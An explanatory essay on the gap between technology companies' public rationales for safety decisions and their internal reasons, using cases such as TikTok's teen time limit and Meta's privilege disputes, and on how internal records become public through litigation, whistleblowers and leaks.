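# Public Rationales and Internal Reasons in Technology Companies' Safety Decisions

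## What a company says and why it acted

Technology companies usually give public explanations for safety decisions such as releasing a product, holding one back or adding a restriction. The reasons people inside the company give one another while making those decisions may match the public explanation fully, partly or hardly at all. Lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries have now made enough internal documents public for outsiders to compare the two accounts.

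In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day on every account belonging to a user under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep watching. In *New features for teens and families on TikTok*, the company's head of trust and safety, Cormac Keenan (2023), presented the limit as a way to help teenagers manage their time, and wrote that TikTok had consulted academic research and experts at Boston Children's Hospital. In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok, and faulty redactions in the complaint exposed passages about the company's internal documents. According to those passages, as the Associated Press reported in *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok had three measures of the feature's success. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction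 in the time teenagers spent on the app. A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and that the company stands by its safeguards.

If Kentucky's account is right, it is hard to say exactly what TikTok did wrong. Keenan never promised that teenagers would spend fewer minutes on the app. He wrote that the passcode would make them take "an active decision" to continue, and a prompt could do that without reducing their daily total. But most parents who read about a time limit would assume it was meant to limit time. Lying, misleading, and merely leaving out the less flattering half of a mixed motive are different charges that need different evidence.

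### Stated rationale, operative reason, internal record

A *stated rationale* is the reason a company gives in public for a decision. The *internal record* is the emails, chats, slides, minutes, research reports and private notes that people inside the company wrote around the time of the decision. A reason is *operative* if the company would have decided differently without it.

We can apply that last definition by asking whether the decision would change if the consideration were removed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a company postpones a product by three months and says it needs the time for safety testing, but it is also short of the servers to run the product. If the tests take three months and the servers will arrive in a week, testing is the operative reason. If those times are reversed, the shortage is. A decision can have several operative reasons, since more than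 one consideration can be necessary to it.

The definition gives an odd result when two reasons are each sufficient alone. If the testing and the servers both need the full three months, removing either one would not change the decision, so neither counts as operative. It is sensible to count the two together as operative. A company that named only the testing would then have given a true but incomplete explanation.

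Executives may also approve a feature for different reasons from one another and from the engineers who built it. The test handles this better than a search for "the real motive" because it requires identifying only what would have changed the outcome, which often depends on the person who could have said no. Kentucky's complaint alleges, for example, that an executive approved the time limit only on condition that it barely affected TikTok's "core metrics". If that is true, protecting those metrics was an operative reason for the feature's final form, whatever its designers hoped it would do for teenagers.

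Philosophers draw a related distinction between reasons that justify an act and reasons that motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be both a good reason for the tax and the government's reason for introducing it. But if members of the government acted partly or entirely because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity still justifies the tax without fully explaining why they introduced it. Company announcements tend not to distinguish the two kinds of reason. "This change will help protect teenagers" gives a reason in favour of the change, but most readers will take it as the company's reason for making it.

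A company's public rationale may match its internal reasons. Evidence of a match in the internal record is also a useful finding, because it gives some reason to believe the company's next explanation.

### Four kinds of gap

Where the accounts do differ, they differ in one or more of these ways.

| Gap | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted reason | A stated rationale that stands in for a different operative reason | A company says it withdrew its voice-cloning tool to prevent fraud, when it did so because the tool was losing money and fraud played no part. |
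| Omitted reason | A consideration or known cost that weighed in the decision, and that the company left out of a rationale that may otherwise be true | The company withdrew the tool because of fraud and because of the losses, and its announcement mentions only the fraud. |
| After-the-fact reason | A rationale that the company composed once it had already taken the decision | The chief executive orders the withdrawal on Monday and on Wednesday asks the policy team for a safety argument. |
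| Factual misstatement | A false or misleading account of what happened or what the company knew, as distinct from a false account of motive | The company says it had received no reports of fraud, when its support staff had logged two hundred. |

One announcement can contain more than one of them. For instance, the policy team's safety argument on Wednesday is probably a substituted reason too. But the chief executive may have acted on a worry about fraud that she had not yet put into words, in which case her staff wrote down a real reason after the decision.

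Only some of these gaps involve lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it to be true. This definition depends on the speaker's belief, so a spokeswoman who says in good faith that the company had no reports of fraud, when it did, has not lied, though the manager who briefed her may have. If the policy team invents a danger it does not believe in, the announcement is a lie even if later research shows the danger to be real.

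A substituted reason is a lie if the company says outright "we did this to prevent fraud" and the people who wrote the sentence know otherwise. Careful drafting avoids the explicit claim. In "Voice cloning carries a serious risk of fraud, and today we are withdrawing our tool", both statements are true, but the reader wrongly infers that the risk of fraud was the reason for the withdrawal. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines this practice, paltering, as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. Some philosophers would still call it lying, because they count any statement made in order to deceive as a lie. Most use the word more narrowly and treat paltering as a different kind of deception.

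After-the-fact reasons are the hardest to describe as lies. A policy team ordered to find an argument may neither believe nor disbelieve what it writes, and wants only an argument that will withstand scrutiny. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech made without regard for whether it is true "bullshit", and *Lying, deception, and related concepts* treats it as a separate concept from lying, alongside spin and partial truth.

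Omitted reasons are probably the most common gap between what a company says and why it acted, and the hardest to judge. Businesses usually have mixed motives. A safety restriction passes through product, legal, finance and communications departments before it reaches the public, and they are unlikely to all approve it for the same reason. A hidden commercial motive therefore doesn't prove that the safety motive was fake, and no one expects a press release to list every consideration.

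Courts have had to decide when an omission misleads investors. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, but its public offering documents did not discuss a coming international rule that would sharply cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel. When the company later announced that customers were contracting for less storage, its share price fell by about 41%, and an investor sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not breach the anti-fraud rule at issue, even where another regulation required the company to speak, but that a half-truth can. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

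An omitted reason, as defined here, is always closer to a half-truth than to silence, because the company has given part of its rationale. Whether the omission misleads depends on what the missing part would have changed. If users who knew about the losses would still have concluded that the company took fraud seriously, little harm is done. If they would have concluded that the tool will return as soon as it can make money, the omission misled them about something important. Awkwardly, the ruling makes it less risky for a company to explain nothing than to explain only part of its reasoning, so a lawyer's safest advice may be to give no reasons at all.

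### Why the reason matters when the act is visible

Anyone could see that TikTok had introduced a time limit. Why care what its managers were thinking?

A company's reasons for a safety decision matter mainly because they help predict what it will do in other cases. Allan Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn't's*, a review of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on blame, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that demand it. The spared man has no cause to mind the motive, but the next prisoner does if sparing him would bring no publicity. Good behaviour tends to continue only where the reason for it still applies, so knowing the reason helps show when to expect it.

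A company's operative reason for launching a safety feature helps predict what it will do when safety begins to hurt its business. Suppose a test shows that a screen-time limit hardly changes how long teenagers watch, as TikTok's own test did, according to Kentucky. A company that wanted to cut their hours will redesign the feature. The result won't matter to a company that wanted favourable coverage, because the coverage has already appeared. The two companies launched the same feature on the same day, and they act differently only when safety begins to hurt their business. Regulators and users most need to foresee what happens then, but they can learn almost nothing about it from the launch.

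People also act directly on the reasons companies give. A legislator who believes that a company restricts its product out of concern for children has less cause to write a law. Companies know this. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), an NPR report on the Kentucky filing, quotes a TikTok executive who called the app's "take a break" videos "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers, though "not altogether effective". A parent who trusts the time limit may stop enforcing one at home. An engineer may take a job, or stay in one, because of what the employer says it would refuse to do for money. If the stated reason is a substitute for the real one, each of them has relied on a commitment that nobody inside the company held.

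### The case for ignoring motive

There is a respectable view that asking why a company acted is a distraction, and that outsiders should judge companies by what they do and the results. John Stuart Mill gave this view its classic form in *Utilitarianism*, where he wrote that when the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality. The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies had objected that a tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him afterwards surely does not act rightly. Mill answered that Davies had confused motive, the feeling that makes someone will an act, with intention, which is what the person wills to do. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, which is a different act from a rescue alone.

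Mill's view has practical merits when applied to companies. Outsiders can often measure results, while motives are spread among dozens of people and are only partly recorded, if at all. If a company protects children because it fears bad headlines, then bad headlines work, and the public should be glad of it. Critics who dismiss every commercially motivated safety measure teach companies that they will get no credit for such measures. They also discourage candour, because a firm whose staff write openly about the publicity value of a safety feature will look worse in court than one whose staff have learned not to.

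These are good reasons not to treat a mixed motive as a scandal, but they do not show that operative reasons can be ignored. Mill accepted the argument from prediction in the same passage, conceding that motive "makes a great difference in our moral estimation of the agent", above all when it reveals a disposition likely to lead to useful or hurtful acts. His condition that the motive make no difference to the act is also hard to meet in product design, where purpose settles many details, such as how easily a user can dismiss the limit, what the company measures, and what result would send the designers back to work. Success measures are evidence of intention in Mill's sense, since they record what the company set out to achieve. Even someone who doesn't care how TikTok's managers felt has reason to ask whether they were trying to reduce screen time.

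The objection still holds in part. When an act is complete and its effects can be measured, it should be judged mostly by those effects. Motive matters more when the act is a commitment about the future or when outsiders cannot see the results.

### Why AI companies raise the question sharply

Decisions by AI developers very often meet both of those conditions. A parent can time a teenager's use of TikTok, but almost nobody outside an AI company can examine a model before its release. Much of what the public knows about a model's dangers and the precautions around it comes from *self-reports*, the company's own published accounts of its safety tests, risks, incidents or reasons. Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, a policy that says which capabilities or risks trigger which precautions. The developer usually writes the framework, runs many of the tests it requires and decides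 whether the results trigger precautions. Outside testers generally work with the access and time that the developer allows them.

Results are also a poor guide, because some of the precautions are meant to prevent rare disasters. A year without a disaster is likely whether or not those precautions work.

Withholding a model is the extreme case, because outsiders have no product to inspect and the announcement may be nearly all the evidence they have. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous looks the same from outside as one that does so because it lacks the computers to serve it, although the second will release its model when the computers arrive.

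## How internal deliberations become public

To tell those two developers apart, the public would need to read what their staff wrote while they were deciding. Companies rarely volunteer such records. More often, an opponent in court, an investigator or a departing employee makes them public, and occasionally someone releases them by accident. Whoever releases the documents also helps choose which ones the public reads.

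### Lawsuits

In the United States, a lawsuit that survives the defendant's first attempts to have it dismissed moves into *discovery*, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. More suits against technology companies now get that far, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), which draws on about 140 documents from ten cases. The plaintiffs request categories of material, and the company's own lawyers search for it and make the first selection, under rules that a judge enforces. Much of the early dispute is about where those lawyers have to search.

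Federal courts have gathered thousands of suits over social media's effects on teenagers before one judge in California. In that litigation, Meta offered to search its files back to 2015 for most subjects. The court instead set a separate starting date for each feature, from 2006 for Facebook's news feed to 2012 for anything not on its list. These dates can determine whether outsiders see the reasons for a design, because engineers usually argue about a feature before they launch it.

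The parties also argue over *custodians*, the people whose files the company must search. YouTube proposed to search the files of its chief executive, Neal Mohan, but not those of his predecessor, Susan Wojcicki. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the court added Wojcicki but limited the search of Mohan's files to 2023 onwards. If Mohan wrote something revealing about a safety feature in 2019, it will probably surface only if another custodian kept a copy.

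At this point the public still hasn't seen the documents. The judge normally issues a protective order, which allows the other side's lawyers to use confidential documents in the case but not to share them. The strictest tiers also limit which expert witnesses may read them. Lawyers who quote a confidential document in a filing must black out the quotation or submit the whole filing under seal. *Unsealing* is a court's decision to make such a filing public, and the company can oppose it passage by passage. In June 2026 the judge overseeing the federal cases, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

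Internal documents can be shown at a public hearing before a judge decides whether to seal them. In October 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles parallel cases in Los Angeles, let the plaintiffs' lawyers display internal documents from Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in open court. The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly because she had not yet ruled on their motion to seal, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Exhibits that lawyers show the jury at trial generally become public, along with the testimony about them.

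Most readers first see an internal document as a quotation in a complaint, the filing in which plaintiffs set out their accusations. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose the sentence, decide where to cut it and supply the context, and no witness has yet explained it. The lawyers are looking for differences between the company's internal and public accounts, so a document in which the two agree is unlikely to appear in a complaint. Stanford Law School's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial* advised readers to watch for the same differences, which it called "daylight" between what employees said internally and what the company told the outside world.

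Trial exhibits are better evidence because the other side can answer them. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states showed a federal jury in Oakland a series of unflattering Instagram documents from 2023. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported that Meta's lawyer Moira Penza countered with an email from the same year, in which Instagram's well-being team told its bosses that it was looking beyond "near-term regulatory requirements" for areas where the company should lead. Someone who relied on the states' filings would probably never have heard of that email.

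### Whistleblowers

In 2021, without waiting for a lawsuit, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress, news organisations and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what companies tell investors. She chose what to copy from the documents her job let her open, and Facebook had no chance to ask a judge to stop her. US rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from reporting to the SEC. The rules don't clearly protect someone who gives the same documents to a newspaper, so a whistleblower who does both takes a risk.

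Because the SEC acts when a company misleads investors, Haugen's eight filings with the agency compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that critics were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company.

Outsiders can test that reply better than most because they can read many of the documents in full. The Public Interest Tech Lab and the Shorenstein Center, both at Harvard, built FBarchive, a searchable collection of Haugen's material. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from the two groups, uses the archive to describe all 19 internal studies of teenagers' health in the SEC filings, including their methods, findings and 70 recommendations. Its premise is that press coverage had given only a broad overview. Readers of a full study can check how many people the researchers asked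 and whether they hedged their conclusion. However, the archive contains only the Facebook files that one employee could reach and thought worth copying.

### Official investigations

Regulators and prosecutors can often compel a company to produce records before anyone sues. Fourteen state attorneys general obtained TikTok's internal messages and studies by subpoena during a two-year investigation. A company can contest such a demand in court, and some official bodies have no power to compel disclosure.

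The public usually gets only the investigators' account of the documents, in a report or a complaint. The documents may come out later, since private plaintiffs often ask for whatever the company gave the government. In the cases over teenagers, plaintiffs asked Meta for every formal government demand about young users' safety and for its answers. Government lawyers also guard their own deliberations. When Meta asked for eight internal memos from the Federal Trade Commission's reviews of its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the court denied the request.

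Sometimes a company's own board hires a law firm to investigate, gives it access to internal files and decides how much of the findings to publish. The driverless-car company Cruise published its lawyers' report, while OpenAI released only a short summary of the review of its 2023 board crisis.

### Leaks, accidents and new owners

Six4Three was a small start-up whose app, Pikinis, helped people find photos of their Facebook friends in swimwear. It sued Facebook in 2015 over the loss of data the app relied on, and received thousands of internal documents in discovery under a protective order. Someone leaked them anonymously to the British journalist Duncan Campbell, who shared them with a few news organisations. In 2019 NBC News published the whole set of almost 7,000 pages, about 4,000 of them internal communications such as emails, chats and presentations, mostly from 2011 to 2015. Solon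 and Farivar noted in *Leaked documents show Facebook leveraged user data to fight rivals* that the British Parliament had apparently obtained the same collection in late 2018.

Facebook's lawyers accused Six4Three and its former lawyers of orchestrating one of the most damaging breaches of a protective order in history. Six4Three's founder swore that he had not leaked the documents. Facebook did not question their authenticity, but said that Six4Three had "cherry-picked" them for its lawsuit and that they gave only one side of the story. This objection has some force even for a leak of this size, because publishing the full set removed the journalists' selection but not that of the lawyers who had requested the documents to win a case.

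Kentucky blacked out confidential passages of its complaint against TikTok at the company's request, but they became public by accident. Allyn explained in *Lawsuit documents reveal what TikTok executives know about app's effect on teenagers* that Sylvia Goodman, a reporter at Kentucky Public Radio, copied a blacked-out passage and pasted it elsewhere, and the hidden words appeared. The filing is now under seal. TikTok condemned NPR for reporting sealed information, and Allyn answered that anyone could have read it on the public docket at the time.

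The leak exposed the state's complaint, which quoted TikTok's internal documents, but not the documents themselves. Readers could not see who wrote TikTok's list of success measures for the time limit, whether it was a draft, or what was on the surrounding pages. TikTok objected that the state took documents out of context, and nobody outside the case can check whether it did.

A company's new owner can release its internal messages without anyone's permission. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk gave a few chosen journalists access to the previous management's messages, and they published extracts as the "Twitter Files". Musk had an obvious interest in making his predecessors look bad, and they could do little to block the release or add to it because they no longer controlled the messages.

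### What companies may withhold as legal advice

Even a company that hands over everything the rules require may withhold a large class of documents under *privilege*, which covers confidential communications with its lawyers made for legal advice. The company's own lawyers first decide which documents qualify and list them in a log. Overclaiming is hard to spot because the other side must challenge those decisions without having read the documents. In March 2026, plaintiffs complained that Meta had taken more than 73,000 documents off its logs and handed them over months after the evidence-gathering stage had closed (Atkins, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, 2026).

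The hardest-fought dispute concerns four Meta documents from November 2022 to July 2023, in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia, which was suing it over harm to teenagers, then took them back as privileged after the District's lawyers flagged them. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ordered Meta to produce them again. She found in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research in order to reduce Meta's liability, when the company already faced related lawsuits.

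Williams relied on the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, under the District's case law, comparable misconduct. She found only probable cause and expressly left open whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta told Bloomberg Law that the communications at issue were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

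Meta won one part of the ruling. In a 2021 interview, its president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then buries results it dislikes. The District argued that Meta could not say this in public and then use privilege to hide contrary evidence. Williams disagreed, because the executive had revealed no legal advice and had not spoken to gain an advantage in court. A company can therefore generally explain a decision to the press and still keep its lawyers' advice about that decision secret.

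OpenAI tried something similar in a copyright case, where plaintiffs asked why it had deleted training datasets made from pirated copies of their books. OpenAI first said that it had deleted them because of "non-use", but claimed privilege over its reasons when the plaintiffs sought evidence about that. The court granted part of the plaintiffs' request, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). When such a privilege claim succeeds, outsiders cannot check the company's stated reason.

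Other judges read the same four Meta documents and reached the opposite result. In January 2026 Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the federal cases, declined to apply the crime-fraud exception. As Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, Kang reasoned that no evidence was lost because Meta had kept the versions of the research documents from before and after the lawyers' advice. In one instance, staff had discussed a change but not made it. Kang ordered Meta to produce the versions and warned that his ruling depended on their existence. The Los Angeles court agreed with him days later. In July the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's petition. Outsiders can see what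 changed in a document under Kang's approach, and Williams's may also let them see the reasons for the change.

Gonzalez Rogers took a third approach in August 2026, asking what the main purpose of each communication was. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. She added that even where the advice is privileged, a witness may describe what the report contained before the lawyer changed it. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) also records that she upheld Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

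Days later, during the Oakland trial, she overruled Kang and gave the states the full text of a chat from 7 July 2023, apparently one of the four disputed documents. Meta's lawyer protested against the ruling. Members of Instagram's well-being team had been watching company lawyers cut and reword slides about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, prepared for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. In the chat, one team member, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. MLex reported that Mosseri told the jury he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and that legal review was there to give him the best information possible.

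The following day Gonzalez Rogers approved a settlement that ended the trial, and at the same hearing she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In September a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse". One of their examples, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, was Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand in privilege logs.

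Safety testing may or may not be privileged. In a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, the court accepted that audits run at the direction of lawyers were privileged, and said that the plaintiffs might find the information in other documents. An AI developer that commissioned its risk assessments through its legal department could try the same argument. A judge like Gonzalez Rogers would require it to show that the tests were mainly for legal advice and not for deciding whether to release a product.

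### Deleted chats, unrecorded decisions and settled cases

A judge can read a privileged document in private, but not one that has been erased. Google's internal chat system let employees turn off a conversation's history, so that its messages were erased within 24 hours. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing antitrust suits over Google's app store, found that the company had left this choice to individual employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. He concluded that Google had meant to keep the chats out of litigation, and later told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt its case. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, also criticised the practice but imposed no penalty for it, because the surviving evidence was enough to decide the case. Google maintained that it had taken reasonable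 steps to preserve evidence, and in early 2023 it changed the setting for employees under a preservation duty.

Berman explains that a federal judge can impose sanctions for missing electronic records only if the company should have preserved them for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. A company that routinely erases messages before any lawsuit is foreseeable does not break this rule.

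Some decisions leave no record because executives made them in conversation. Lawyers can ask about these under oath, but the answers depend on the witness's memory and willingness to help. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, testified in Oakland that he could not remember writing a document that named him as its lead author. He answered "I don't know" so often that the judge began questioning him herself. A witness asked about a meeting without minutes has even less to jog his memory, and the lawyer has no record to confront him with.

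Settlements cut disclosure short. The Oakland trial might have lasted six to eight weeks, and Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Tech Policy Press' *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*. As of 25 August, Mosseri was the most senior executive to have testified, and the next day the judge approved Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with the states. Many of the documents that jurors saw that week had not appeared in three earlier trials against Meta in 2026, so the remaining weeks would probably have brought out more. In a statement from his office, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that Meta would introduce time limits, overnight blocks and other changes within months. The settlement may well have been better for teenagers than continuing the trial, but exhibits generally stay confidential if no lawyer has shown them in court or persuaded a judge to unseal them.

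### Do companies learn to write less?

Many company lawyers would conclude from all this that companies should put less in writing. Meta's staff seem to have thought their own lawyers had reached that conclusion. Cristina Foung, another member of the Instagram team, wrote in the July 2023 chat that the edits were meant to avoid "more facebook files", a reference to the Wall Street Journal's name for its series on Haugen's documents. Foung was guessing at the lawyers' motives, though her guess is plausible.

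Business groups argue that courts make the problem worse when they override privilege. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed jointly with the trade association NetChoice in the District of Columbia case, warns that companies will consult their lawyers less and censor their own communications. It defends "document hygiene" as an ordinary part of legal work and cites a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". Some of the advice it describes is harmless. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be using the word loosely, and asking employees to mark opinions as opinions makes a record more accurate.

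The Chamber's case is weak as an argument about public knowledge, because outsiders can't see a frank memo if it stays privileged. Its better point is that if employees remove figures from a presentation because they fear a future trial, the executives who see it decide with less information. Fogu raised this worry in the chat, writing that the lawyers' changes "could change the outcome of the discussions". He later testified that the team had moved the removed data to later in the deck, which would mean the executives still got the information. He also testified that the meeting with Mosseri led to Instagram's Teen Accounts, a set of protections launched in 2024.

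Large organisations also struggle to stop employees from writing things down. The Instagram employees were told to limit what the slides contained, and they discussed the instruction in a chat that a jury read three years later. Courts can also make deleting or revising records less useful by penalising missing records, as Donato did, or requiring companies to produce earlier drafts, as Kang did. In August 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to disclose who had edited and viewed dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*.

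None of these remedies can reveal the results of a study that a company never ran. Williams read one of the four Meta documents as describing lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. Haugen could copy 19 studies only because Facebook had carried them out. She would have found no such studies at a competitor that had never asked its teenage users how they felt. Companies that investigate their own products are therefore the most exposed.

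## Inferring a company's reason from its records

An internal document is usually good evidence of what its author thought at the time, but it is weaker evidence of why the company acted, because the author may have had no part in the decision or may have been one of a dozen people who made it.

The invented company that withdrew its voice-cloning tool cited the risk of fraud. If a lawsuit revealed an internal email saying, "This tool loses money every day. Kill it," the email alone wouldn't show that the talk of fraud was a cover story. A newspaper that printed it as proof could still be right about the company's motive.

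### What to ask of a document

A record is stronger evidence of a company's reason if its writer took part in the decision. If a junior analyst wrote the email and nobody who could withdraw the tool read it, it shows that one employee disliked the losses. The email is much stronger evidence if it came from the head of products who ordered the withdrawal. Employees just outside a decision often write confidently about the motives of the people who made it. The Instagram team's chat about its slides, for example, is direct evidence of what the lawyers changed but not of why.

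Whether a document was written before or after a decision affects what it can show about the company's reason. An email from the week before could have influenced the decision. One from the week after may record what the head of products had been thinking all along, or it may be the first draft of a justification. The relevant date is when the company made the decision, which can be weeks before the announcement. If the chief executive had already made up her mind, a safety memo written before the press release still gives an after-the-fact reason. Later documents deserve more weight when they embarrass the people who wrote them, who had little to gain by making them up.

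A record may contain an objection to a decision without giving the reason for it. Suppose an engineer warned that criminals would use a tool, and the company launched it anyway. The warning proves that someone foresaw the danger. If it reached the executives, it also proves that they knew, which matters a great deal if the company later says nobody raised a concern. But it doesn't show why they went ahead. They may have thought the engineer was wrong, believed that a late fix had solved the problem, or cared more about the revenue. Their reply to the engineer, if they sent one, is better evidence of their reasons than the warning.

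Finally, a reason was operative only if the company would have decided differently without it. This is the hardest thing to establish from documents, because they rarely record what the company would otherwise have done. Sometimes an executive states it outright. Kentucky alleges that one at TikTok approved the time limit only if it barely affected the company's core metrics. More often, the evidence comes from comparing decisions. For example, a company may have withdrawn a tool that lost money and that criminals used for fraud. If it kept another tool that lost just as much money but posed no risk of fraud, losses alone were not enough to make it withdraw a product, and fraud probably mattered. If it kept a profitable tool that criminals used just as often, the losses probably mattered. If it did both, it seems to have needed both reasons.

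An email can satisfy the first three questions but not this one. For example, the head of products may have written "Kill it" before the withdrawal because of the losses, without knowing that the chief executive was about to order the withdrawal because of the fraud.

### When executives agree for different reasons

Even perfect evidence about each executive's reasons may not establish a reason for the company's decision. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on whether to delay a product. They agree that they should delay it if the safety tests are unfinished, if the company lacks the computing capacity to run it, or if the company would benefit from letting a rival launch first. Otherwise, they agree that they should release it on time. They disagree about which of these conditions hold.

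| | Tests unfinished? | Too little computing capacity? | Better to wait for the rival? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The vote for delay is unanimous, yet a majority rejects every reason for it.

A group's majority views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem also affects methods other than majority voting. They considered methods of combining opinions on connected questions that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. They showed that no such method can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent.

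A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of those conditions. It could vote on the reasons and let the decision follow from them, but then these three executives would release the product on time even though all of them want to delay it. Or it could vote only on the decision. Most companies probably do this, and the press office then has to give a public reason for a decision when the group never settled on one.

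If the press office writes "because we need more time for safety tests", it has given Ana's reason. Whether that was also the company's operative reason depends on who had the power to decide. If a delay needed all three votes, the product would have come out on time without Ana's worry about the tests, so safety was an operative reason, as were the other two. If two votes were enough, Ben and Carla would have delayed the product without her, so no single reason was operative, only the three together. If Ana was the chief executive and the others only advised her, safety was the operative reason and theirs made no difference.

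Carla's message about the rival is authentic, gives a reason for the delay, and was written before the vote by someone who took part in it. A plaintiff's lawyer could still use it to badly mislead a jury about the decision, and the company's lawyer could do so just as easily with Ana's messages. Anyone reading Carla's or Ana's messages needs to know who could have forced or blocked the delay.

### How courts infer pretext

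In law, a *pretext* is a stated reason that is not the real one. American employment law has a standard procedure for exposing pretexts, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, during a general cut in its workforce. Green thought the company had laid him off because of his race, and he joined a protest in which drivers stopped their cars on the roads to its plant at the start of the morning shift. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing his part in illegal protests.

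Under the Court's test, the applicant must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for the rejection, as McDonnell Douglas did. Most employers can do this easily. The applicant then gets a fair chance to prove that the reason is a pretext. The Court suggested that Green could do so by showing that the company had kept or hired white workers who had taken part in similar illegal acts.

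This comparison is like the one between the voice-cloning tool and the company's other products. It tests what the employer would have done if the applicant's race had been different and everything else had been the same, and it doesn't require an email admitting the reason.

Some judges and litigants are challenging the procedure. When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He argued that the Court had designed the procedure for trials before a judge, and that it is poorly suited to the earlier stage where judges now also use it, when they decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The Court turned away a similar challenge in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview (2026). The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026) describes an appeal in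 which two of the three judges followed the procedure but invited someone to bring a case that would end it.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes another challenge, a petition to the Supreme Court on whether an employee should have to disprove the employer's reason at all, given that a decision can have more than one motivating factor under the law. An employer might have turned down an applicant both for blocking a road and for being black. Checking whether a company's stated reason is false works well when the company has substituted it for the real one, but can miss a reason the company left out.

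Some courts also let employees get a trial by assembling enough circumstantial evidence of discrimination, without following the steps of *McDonnell Douglas*. In December 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia ruled that a judge had wrongly merged this standard, called the "convincing mosaic", with the pretext test, the National Law Review reported. Historians and journalists also mostly infer reasons by assembling circumstantial evidence.

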